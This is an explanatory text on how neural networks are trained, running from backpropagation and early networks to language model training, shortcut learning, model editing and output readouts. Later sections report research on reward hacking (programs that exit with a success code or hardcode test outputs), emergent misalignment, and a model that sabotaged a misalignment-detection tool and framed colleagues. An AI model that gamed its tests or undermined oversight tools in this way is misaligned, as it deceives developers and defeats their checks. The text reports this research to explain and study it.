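Hidden units have no target values, so backpropagation calculates how the error at the output would change if a hidden unit were slightly more active. From this, it calculates how the error would change if each weight leading into that unit were slightly larger. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently discovered variants of the method at about the same time.

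The calculation requires units whose output changes smoothly. With a sharp threshold, a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect, so it doesn't show which direction is better. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the S-shaped logistic function, or sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which Dawson's perceptron also used.

The smallest useful example is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output unit, without biases. The input x and the target t are both 1. The weight w₁ from the input to the hidden unit is 0.5, and the weight w₂ from the hidden unit to the output is 1. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is half the squared error, L = ½(t − y)², where y is the output.

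The forward pass computes the activations:

- The hidden unit receives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and produces h = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.623 (0.6225 to four places).
- The output unit receives 1 × 0.623 and produces y = σ(0.623) ≈ 0.651.
- The loss is ½ × (1 − 0.651)² ≈ 0.061.

The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies the effects along the chain:

1. A small increase in the output changes the loss at a rate of y − t ≈ −0.349. The minus sign means that a higher output would reduce the loss.
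2. The output changes with its weighted sum at a rate of y(1 − y) ≈ 0.227, the slope of the sigmoid at that point. The loss therefore changes with this sum at a rate of −0.349 × 0.227 ≈ −0.079. This number is the output unit's error signal.
3. The sum is w₂ × h, so it changes with w₂ at a rate of h. The gradient for w₂, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, is −0.079 × 0.623 ≈ −0.049.
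4. The same sum changes with h at a rate of w₂, which is 1. The loss thus changes with the hidden activation at a rate of −0.079 × 1 ≈ −0.079.
5. The slope of the hidden unit's sigmoid is h(1 − h) ≈ 0.235, which gives the hidden unit an error signal of −0.079 × 0.235 ≈ −0.019.
6. The input is 1, so the gradient for w₁ is also about −0.019.

Step 4 shows that the hidden unit should be more active in this case, although the teacher could not give it a target.

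Gradient descent then moves each weight against its gradient. With a learning rate of 1, w₁ rises from 0.5 to about 0.519 and w₂ from 1 to about 1.049. A new forward pass gives a hidden activation of 0.627 and an output of 0.659, and the loss on this example falls from 0.0610 to 0.0582. Real training repeats the step thousands or millions of times, for many examples that pull the weights in different directions.

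The weight w₂ changed more than w₁ because w₁ affects the output through one more sigmoid, whose slope is never above 0.25. In a chain of ten such units with weights of 1, the slopes would shrink the signal by a factor of at least a million. This is one reason networks with many layers were hard to train for a long time, and why later designers mostly replaced the sigmoid in hidden layers.

The direction of a hidden unit's correction depends on the weights above it. If w₂ were −1 instead of 1, the hidden unit would be holding the output down, and the same calculation would lower w₁ by about 0.035 instead of raising it. If w₂ were 0, w₁ would not change at all on this step. When a hidden unit connects to several units above it, backpropagation adds up the effects:

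hidden error signal = h(1 − h) × (w_a × δ_a + w_b × δ_b + …),

where δ_a and δ_b are the error signals of the units above and w_a and w_b are the weights leading to them. The same formula gives the error signals for the next layer down, and so on to the inputs. The whole backward pass costs about as much computation as the forward pass. Someone who instead tested a million weights by changing them one at a time would need about a million forward passes for a single update.

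The formula also explains why training starts from small random weights. If two hidden units started with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive the same corrections and remain identical. The random values influence which feature each unit learns, though they have no meaning in themselves.

### Solutions that surprised the designers

Backpropagation lacks the perceptron rule's guarantee. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where any small change to the weights makes the result worse, even though a better setting exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and only two runs got stuck. In both, the network had two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. It gave an output of 0.5 for two of the four patterns, and further training only made the weights larger. Training was generally faster with more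 hidden units. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that the average number of presentations needed to learn XOR fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

They printed one successful run in full. The network had one hidden unit, as in their hand-drawn solution, but after 558 passes through the four patterns this unit came on when *neither* input was on. The direct connections from the inputs to the output handled the case where both were on. Someone who expected the hidden unit to detect that case would have misread the network.

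Another task was to decide whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its centre. To the researchers' surprise, two hidden units were always enough. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) printed the weights of one such network in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a short paper in *Nature*. For each hidden unit, the weights on two mirror-image inputs are equal in size but opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern adds up to zero. The three sizes are about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, close to a ratio of 1:2:4, so each of the eight patterns that can appear on one half of the row contributes a different sum, and only its mirror image can cancel it. If the total is not zero, one of the hidden units comes on and switches the output off.

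The researchers called this solution more elegant than any they had considered. They had supplied the 64 patterns, the right answers and a network capable of such a solution, but not the idea of using powers of two. They could work out from the trained weights how the network did it, partly because it was so small.

### The family-tree network

The best-known example in the *Nature* paper concerns family relationships rather than a logical puzzle like XOR or symmetry. Rumelhart and colleagues drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve members each. They turned the trees into 104 facts, each consisting of a person, one of twelve relationships such as father or niece, and a second person. For example, Colin has an aunt called Margaret. Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to switch on the output unit for the second person,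 or the units for both people when there were two right answers, as with Colin's aunts.

The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship. To present Colin, the researchers switched on his unit and left the other 23 people's units off. The network was not given the names or family trees, and the encoding carried no information about kinship. Colin's pattern differed from his sister's exactly as much as from an Italian grandfather's.

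The units for people connected to six hidden units, and the units for relationships connected to a separate six. Both groups fed a central layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 output units. Six units were too few for each of the 24 people to have their own, so the network had to represent each person as a pattern across the whole group. The network had 576 connection weights, and nobody set their final values by hand.

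Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 passes, then looked at the weights from each person to the six hidden units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, and a third their branch of the family. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar patterns.

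Nobody had labelled anyone as English or as a member of the oldest generation, but the facts contain this information indirectly. English people have only English relatives, and a person's father is always one generation above. A hidden unit that separates the generations helps the network answer many questions, and backpropagation strengthens whatever reduces the error. Nobody specified the feature in the sense that nobody named it or gave it a target, but the researchers did choose the data that made it useful.

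The network also answered the four held-out questions correctly. In a companion paper, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton explained why this took more than matching inputs to their usual outputs. In training, the first person in a test question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one, so counting which inputs and outputs occurred together would have favored other answers. The network had to use something that the person shared with others, which the patterns over the hidden units could provide.

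Random guesses among 24 people would almost never get all four questions right, so luck is a poor explanation, but four questions are too few to show how often such a network would fail. The task also suited this kind of generalisation unusually well, since each family was an exact copy of the other. The three readable units are a selection, and the paper gives no such simple description of the network's other hidden units. Later sections discuss how researchers read hidden units in larger networks and check what they find.

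The same approach worked at a much larger scale in the 2012 image-recognition contest. In *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the two traditions in AI, a computer vision researcher recalls that the leading error rates had been about 27 percent and the trained network cut this to 17. The competitors had spent years designing the features that their programs extracted from images, and they expected to be able to explain each choice. By his account, a network of about 100 million parameters had formed better features from examples. Cardon and colleagues describe the change as a reversal in which the system produces the rules or the program instead of receiving them as input.

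### What people still write

It would be wrong to conclude that nobody designs a trained network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule, all of which are explicit. Someone also has to decide when to stop. For the family-tree network, these decisions were as follows:

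| Decision | What Rumelhart and colleagues chose |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 36 input units, hidden layers of 12, 12 and 6 units, and 24 output units, with people and relationships kept apart at first |
| Data | 100 facts about two families of identical structure, with one input unit per person |
| Loss function | Half the squared error, counted as zero if an output that should be on was above 0.8 or one that should be off was below 0.2 |
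| Optimiser | Gradient descent in which each step also carried on part of the previous one, with larger steps after the first 20 passes |
| Stopping point | 1,500 passes |

They also shrank each weight by 0.2 percent after every update, so that only weights that helped to reduce the error would stay large. They did this to make the weights easier to interpret, which partly explains why the picture of nationality, generation and branch is so neat.

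These choices also affect whether training works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls training a fine art, since success may depend on subtle adjustments to the algorithm and the training set. Cardon and colleagues argue that researchers had to build suitable architectures, calculations and datasets, and defend them against sceptics, before learning from examples produced anything useful. They therefore object to the idea that the results come from the data alone.

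Simon and colleagues argue that complexity, not opacity, is the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning. Researchers can measure every weight, activation and gradient, but the interactions are hard to follow. This is why the list of written decisions is not enough to work out what the network will do. Each decision is short and clear, but none specifies the 1:2:4 weight ratio in the symmetry network.

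### Weights as software

In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the car maker Tesla, gave this division of labour a popular name in his essay "Software 2.0". According to the notes on a later lecture, Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), Software 1.0 consists of explicit instructions that a programmer writes, while Software 2.0 is written in a language that is unfriendly to humans, such as the weights of a neural network. People limit the search to a subset of possible programs that backpropagation and gradient descent can search efficiently. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Karpathy says that people specify objectives and gradient descent searches for networks that do well on them.

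The comparison fits the symmetry network well. A programmer using ordinary methods would have had to think of a way to compare the two halves of the row. Rumelhart and colleagues instead specified a goal (the right answer for every pattern) and a search space (all the weight settings of a network with two hidden units), and training found the procedure. "Search" is a slightly misleading word, though, because gradient descent keeps changing a single program, using only local information about which direction reduces the loss, rather than comparing many finished programs.

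Designers who specify only a network's goal can still influence its procedure, as the family-tree network shows. Its designers did not say how to represent a family, but by separating people from relationships and giving the people only six units, they made some representations much easier for the network to learn than others. The choice of training data also influences the procedure. Karpathy said that humans in Software 2.0 label examples and maintain datasets. In the lecture he described this as difficult work, since lane markings vary between countries and even traffic lights can be ambiguous. He wanted tools for this new kind of programmer that would display a dataset, flag likely labelling errors and suggest what to label next. If the finished program makes a mistake, its maintainers usually change the examples and train again, whereas a MYCIN programmer would have edited a rule.

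The objective is also narrower than what the designers want. It scores the network on particular examples, or on results that a procedure can check, and may leave much other behaviour undetermined.

Recent experiments suggest that a network's weights can be written without optimisation. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced "weight-space programming", in which a general-purpose language model reads or writes another network's weights directly as numbers. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated their experiments with a different language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Starting from all-zero weights and without feedback, the model wrote networks for five simple control tasks and games. Four of these networks beat ones trained for 100,000 steps with a standard reinforcement learning method, although full training took 5 or 10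 million steps. All the written networks implemented controllers already known from textbooks, so the language model was translating an available procedure into weights, much as a person can do for XOR.

Writing weights is harder when nobody can state the procedure. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, gave a language model only a table of examples and asked for every weight of a small network. The model could not run code or test the weights. Its networks matched the best possible solution on some artificial problems and, on two, beat the same architecture trained by gradient descent. The model failed on two others, where the pattern ran at an angle to the coordinates it had analysed. Another language model later solved one of these, so that failure was not inherent in the method.

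Under Garrido Merchán's definition, weight-space programming may use any description of the task, including a table of data, but never the behaviour of the network being built. Gradient descent depends on that behaviour, since every update starts from the network's own errors. "Software written by optimisation" therefore accurately describes how people obtain nearly all large networks, including the language models in these experiments. It does not define what weights are, because a person or a program can also write them on purpose when the task is small enough or the procedure is already known.

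## What training leaves open

Writing a network's weights by hand means deciding how it will solve its task, while training it leaves some of that open. Training can produce any weights that get the training examples right, whatever those weights would do with other inputs.

### Four alarms from the same two examples

The fire alarm should sound for smoke and heat together, but not for either alone. Suppose its trainer has only examples of real fires with both signals and quiet rooms with neither, so the two signals always agree during training. With the same threshold of 1 and learning rate of 0.3 as before, the perceptron rule produces four different alarms from four sets of starting weights.

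| Starting weights (smoke, heat) | Corrections | Final weights | Smoke alone | Heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0 | 0 | 1.2, 0 | Sounds | Silent |
| 0, 1.2 | 0 | 0, 1.2 | Silent | Sounds |
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | Silent | Silent |
| 1.1, 1.1 | 0 | 1.1, 1.1 | Sounds | Sounds |

All four alarms are right on every training example, and more training on the same examples would never change them. They respond differently when someone burns toast or the sun heats the detector. Only the alarm that started from zero does what the trainer wanted, though it fits the examples no better than the other three.

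When several solutions fit the data equally well, as in the blocking experiment, the data underdetermines the solution. For the alarm, two more examples, smoke alone and heat alone, each with silence as the target, would rule out the three wrong alarms. But the trainer has to think of adding them. With twenty cues that always agree, the training examples cover only 2 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations.

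The strength of a cue also matters. Suppose two cues always occur together, and the target is 1 when they do. The first cue has a value of 1 and the second a value of 3, perhaps because the second is a high-contrast mark in an image. Under the Widrow-Hoff rule, weights that start at 0 grow in the ratio 1:3, in proportion to their inputs. They settle at 0.1 and 0.3, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. The first cue alone now produces 0.1 and the second 0.9, so the unit depends mostly on the stronger cue even though both were equally reliable in training.

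### The horse classifier and the source tag

Machine learning researchers call it "shortcut learning" when a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers intended it to use. They also speak of "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse famous around 1900 for seeming able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on subtle facial expressions of his questioners and could not answer when he did not see a face.

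*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known shortcut in an image classifier. The study compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of an image for a simpler trained classifier. Both were very accurate on the test images. But the researchers calculated how much each pixel had contributed to the answer "horse" and found that the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

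They then cut the tag out of a picture, which made the older classifier much less confident that it showed a horse but hardly changed the network's answer. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The test scores could not have revealed this, because the test images came from the same collection and had the same tags. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the collection's makers had gathered the images automatically from the photo site Flickr, and no organiser or participant in the associated contest noticed the tags for many years.

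The faulty horse classifier was not a neural network, but the neural network also used a shortcut. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding software had added to make the images square. This padding was usually plain blue because aeroplanes are photographed against the sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's answers. Earlier training on other images may explain why the network did not rely on the tag, but Lapuschkin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

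They also studied a network trained by reward to play a video pinball game. It scored better than human players without using the flippers. Instead, it nudged the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty, keeping the ball rolling over a high-scoring switch. The score was the whole specification, and it did not require the network to use the flippers.

### How a language model is trained

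A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first stage, developers show the model a huge amount of existing text and adjust its weights to reduce the loss. The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the loss is about 1.39 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, and about 0.11 if it gave 0.9.

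The error signal at each output is again the target minus the actual value. It is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for "Paris", and 0 minus its own probability for every other token. The model receives the right answer at every step, and backpropagation carries the correction down through the layers. But the answer is right only in the sense that the text continued that way. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes OpenAI's early programming model Codex, gives the example of a user whose code contains subtle mistakes. The model may continue with code that looks good but is wrong, even if it is capable of better, because flawed code tends to be followed by more flawed code.

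In the second stage, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations, requests paired with good answers written by people or another model. The loss is the same as in the first stage, so the model still learns to predict the given answer token by token, although many other answers would have been just as acceptable.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score, called a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human feedback, feedback from another AI system, and automatic checkers, which suit mathematics and programming. For human feedback, people usually compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer a person will prefer. Unlike the language model, the reward model has a right answer to learn from, the person's actual choice.

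| Stage | Material | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing text | The right token at every position |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Requests with example answers | The right token at every position of the answer |
| Reinforcement learning from preferences | The model's own answers | A score from a reward model |
| Reinforcement learning with checkers | The model's own answers | A score from a program |

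One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of four programs pass their tests and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.5. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful programs and lowers it for those in the other two. A bad line in a program that passed becomes more likely along with the good ones. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so the comparison provides no training signal.

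Reward also leaves open how a model succeeds. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns rewards by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model can write a program that exits with a success code before any test has run, or one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected results. If the scoring only checks for a pass, either program earns the same reward as a correct solution.

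### Broad misconduct from insecure code

The alternatives that training leaves open in a language model can differ much more than two visual cues in an image. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The requests did not ask for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026.

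How often it happened depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the usual figure of 20 percent comes from eight questions the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions those researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, the rate rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompts resembled a coding task.

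In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The answers were identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from how the requests changed the meaning of the code.

Here too, training could find more than one solution. A model can reduce its loss on the insecure code by learning to put flaws in programs, or by becoming more like a malicious or careless writer in general, and the training examples fit both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a model learns to imitate many sorts of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then strengthens the characters who would plausibly write the fine-tuning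 answers, along with the rest of their behaviour. They base this partly on measurements of the model's internal activity.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and also found it after training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It appeared with reinforcement learning too, when a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. A grader's single number per answer carries far less information than a written example, so most of the broad behaviour must have come from what the model had learned before. This counts against a simple explanation of the earlier results, that fine-tuning data written by a model told to be wrong might have passed on more of that model's character than intended.

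The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on both secure and insecure code. Only two showed a significant difference in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it in one run out of two. In most of the affected runs, the model learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned elsewhere. Stopping early avoided a significant effect while keeping 93 percent of the learned task on average. This may have left an effect too small to detect, and choosing the stopping point requires a test that already covers the unwanted behaviour, but the finding suggests that some of the damage comes from training for longer than the task needs.

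### Cheating on tests, and permission to cheat

Imperfect rewards are an ordinary part of developing commercial models, unlike deliberate training on 6,000 insecure programs. On 21 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on programming tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the researchers taught a pretrained model about some reward hacks, either by putting hints in its instructions or by training it on artificial documents that described them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's real programming environments, where those hacks worked.

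The model learned to hack "pervasively", a word that CyberScoop's *Claude breaks bad if you teach it to cheat* quotes from the paper. It also behaved badly in tests unrelated to passing programs, such as by cooperating with hackers or framing colleagues. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from chat-style tests, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

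Anthropic then changed the model's training instructions but kept the rewards the same. Strict warnings against hacking increased misalignment. Instructions that presented hacking as acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompts, reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, though the model still hacked. Anthropic's explanation is that pretraining has linked cheating with other misconduct, and that permission breaks the link. A model that cheats despite a prohibition also practises disobedience. The company has since adopted inoculation prompts in training its Claude models.

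Outside researchers have confirmed parts of this. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models. Most learned to hack, but the resulting misalignment was inconsistent. One model trained on artificial documents framed an innocent colleague in 65 percent of trials, but its average across all the tests was 12.8 percent. A comparison model that had no chance to hack also became somewhat worse. Golechha and colleagues agreed, in reply to a reader, that their trial of changed instructions was too noisy to settle much. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, but scored zero on their main test of misalignment.

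A later replication gives clearer evidence about the effect of the instructions. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that correct solutions would fail. The models that learned to hack did so nearly all the time. When the instructions did not permit hacking, these models' misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack when the instructions gave permission.

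Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to reward hack in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking and defended this view when challenged. But when it learned to hack, its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher in every run than without the documents. The model's answers about reward hacking therefore poorly predicted how later training would affect it.

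Permission during training also has a drawback, which is that the rewarded behaviour may come to depend on the instruction that permits it. An instruction that appears in every training example is another cue for the behaviour, much like the stronger cue that the unit depended on in the two-cue example. Experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained with an instruction that pointed to a loophole used the loophole nearly 100 percent of the time, but almost never after the instruction was removed.

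Dubiński and colleagues got less consistent results when they trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When prompted without the instruction, most of these models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31 percent of the time. When prompted with the instruction, the models trained with it nearly always gave that name. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. These models were fine-tuned on demonstrations, and the effect was weaker in experiments closer to Anthropic's method, where models trained on their own answers or on written reasoning.

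### Repair by retraining

Training a faulty network on more examples is the counterpart of rewriting a rule in a program like MYCIN, and it can work very well. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent, and the one that remained was a doubtful case. Fine-tuning instead on 120 examples of correct health advice, unrelated to programming, reduced them to 0.5 percent. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, and on a broader set of tests some bad behaviours did not return fully to their original level.

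Retraining can also leave a fault that the tests do not detect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned when an instruction told it to format them like code. The gap was far larger when they mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, and to 22.3 percent of the same questions with the formatting instruction. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions would have thought the good examples had solved the problem.

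### Editing weights directly

Another option is to find the weights behind a particular answer and change them without retraining the whole network. Meng and colleagues introduced a well-known method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It changes one fact at a time, such as the city a landmark is in.

ROME works on a single weight matrix W in one of the model's layers. The matrix turns a list of activations k into another list, Wk. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, one can treat such a matrix as a memory in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. An edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris takes three steps:

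1. Run the model on text that mentions the Space Needle, and record the key k* that enters the matrix at the last token of the name.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if it came out of the matrix at that point. The weights stay fixed during this search, which also uses sampled inputs whose outputs should not change, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes.
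3. Add a change Δ to the matrix so that k* now produces v*.

In its simplest form, the change is

Δ = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*·k*),

where k*ᵀ is the key written as a row. The whole matrix Δ comes from just two lists of numbers, which is what "rank one" means. The formula also shows where side effects come from. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*·k) / (k*·k*).

If k* is (1, 0), a key of (0, 1) has no overlap with it and keeps its old value. A key of (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 percent of the change meant for the Space Needle. ROME reduces this spillover by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text, but a layer handles far more subjects than its keys have dimensions, so an edit cannot in general avoid affecting other subjects.

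Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and they acknowledged limits including that each edit works in only one direction. After an edit changes a model's answer to where the Space Needle is, the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for a famous landmark in Seattle, and changing that takes a second edit.

A later evaluation, *ThinkEval* (2025), tested five editing techniques on three models. The techniques handled direct questions about the edited fact well, but a chain of related questions could often still recover the old fact, and the edits disrupted other knowledge connected to it. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the model should also say that it is in France. A rule-based program that derives the country from the city would make that change automatically.

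Some side effects are much harder to anticipate. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model's free text before and after ROME edits to facts such as the capital of Albania. The edited model often wrote about politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change.

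Newer methods are designed to limit the damage. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) constrains how far an edit can spread through related knowledge, and reports more precise edits that are no less effective. Evaluations have also become more thorough. For example, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks general benchmarks, random text and other contexts that need the same words, and applies 100 edits in a row to see whether side effects accumulate.

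### Whether rules are easier to repair

Rule-based programs can also be hard to maintain. Editing one of XCON's rules could have effects elsewhere in the program, and maintainers of a large rule base have to rerun old cases after a change, just as evaluators of edited networks do. Retraining has an advantage, because it can remove a fault that nobody has located, while a maintainer has to find a faulty rule before rewriting it. For example, Wang and colleagues did not need to know which weights had made GPT-4o misaligned.

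The two kinds of repair differ more in what a maintainer can check afterwards. The text of an edited rule states when it applies, and a program can list every other rule that uses the same facts. That list may be long and tedious to work through, but it shows where to look. A change to a network's weights comes with no such list, so developers depend on test cases they think of themselves. For the model trained on insecure code, the revealing test was an instruction to format answers like code. Dubiński and colleagues thought to try it because they knew what was in the training data, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have guessed it.

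## Reading the output: from unit activity to an answer

A network produces a set of activations in its last layer. To test the network, people turn these numbers into an answer and compare it with the correct one. They choose the procedure for doing this, called a readout, and different readouts can give different answers from the same activations.

### Lamps and voltages on the Mark I

The eight lamps of the Mark I Perceptron showed only whether the total voltage at each response unit had exceeded its threshold.

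Suppose a pattern produces 300 millivolts at the first response unit, 40 at the second and nothing at the others, and the threshold is 5 millivolts. In the simplest setting, the first two units switch on. But as Hay and colleagues explained, the operator could also wire the response units to inhibit each other, and use a threshold that started high and gradually fell. The first unit would then switch on before the second could, and keep it off. The same pattern and weights can therefore light two lamps or one, depending on the readout.

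The lamps also didn't show how close a decision was, since 6 millivolts would light a lamp just as well as 600. For analysis, the operator could use a voltmeter to measure the values behind each response unit. Hay and colleagues wrote that the distribution of these values over a set of patterns contains "more information about the results of its training" than a count of ones and zeros. For example, the operator could see that the machine had only just classified a pattern correctly.

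### NETtalk's nearest phoneme

NETtalk needed a more elaborate readout. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes how this network learned to convert written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. It received seven letters at a time and had to give the phoneme for the middle one, using the other six as context. Each position had 29 input units, for the letters of the alphabet, punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The network had 18,629 weights, including the thresholds.

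Most of the output units represented articulatory properties, such as where in the mouth a speaker forms the sound and whether it is voiced (the vocal cords vibrate). Five others represented stress and syllable boundaries. No phoneme had its own unit, so each was coded as a combination of articulatory properties. The sound "b" is labial (formed with the lips), a stop (it briefly blocks the air) and voiced. The code for "p" was the same except that "p" is not voiced.

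The output units produced graded values, so their pattern rarely matched any phoneme's code exactly. Sejnowski and Rosenberg treated the output and the codes as vectors in 26-dimensional space. The network's answer was the phoneme whose code made the smallest angle with the output. They also tried choosing the phoneme whose code was the shortest straight-line distance from the output. The invented output in the table shows that the two methods can give different answers. Units not listed are at 0.

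| | Labial | Stop | Voiced | Angle to the output | Distance to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | | |
| Code for "b" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.59 |
| Code for "p" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 21° | 0.50 |

The network's answer is "b" if measured by angle and "p" if measured by distance. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that distance gave slightly better results, but reported their figures for the angle.

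A network trained on 1,024 words from a transcript of a child's informal speech gave the right phoneme 95 percent of the time after 50 passes. On the next 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training, it scored 78 percent. A larger network with 120 hidden units reached 98 percent on the 1,000 most common English words. Without further training, it scored 77 percent on a dictionary of 20,012 words. The dictionary included the 1,000 training words, so the score on new words alone must have been slightly lower.

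These percentages count phonemes rather than words. If mistakes were independent, a network that is right 78 percent of the time would get a whole five-letter word right only about 29 percent of the time. But many of NETtalk's mistakes were between similar sounds, such as the "th" in "thesis" and the one in "these". Sejnowski and Rosenberg also played the phonemes through a commercial speech synthesiser, and found the text understandable after ten passes of training.

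### Softmax and the choice of the next word

The last layer of a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T)),

where sᵢ is the score of token i, n is the size of the vocabulary and T is a positive number called the temperature. The developer or user sets the temperature, which is not one of the trained weights. At a temperature of 1, each extra point of score makes a token about 2.72 times as probable relative to the others.

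Suppose a text begins "The soup tastes" and only three words can come next: "good" with a score of 2, "salty" with 1 and "odd" with 0. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities in the middle row.

| Temperature | "good" (score 2) | "salty" (score 1) | "odd" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
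| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

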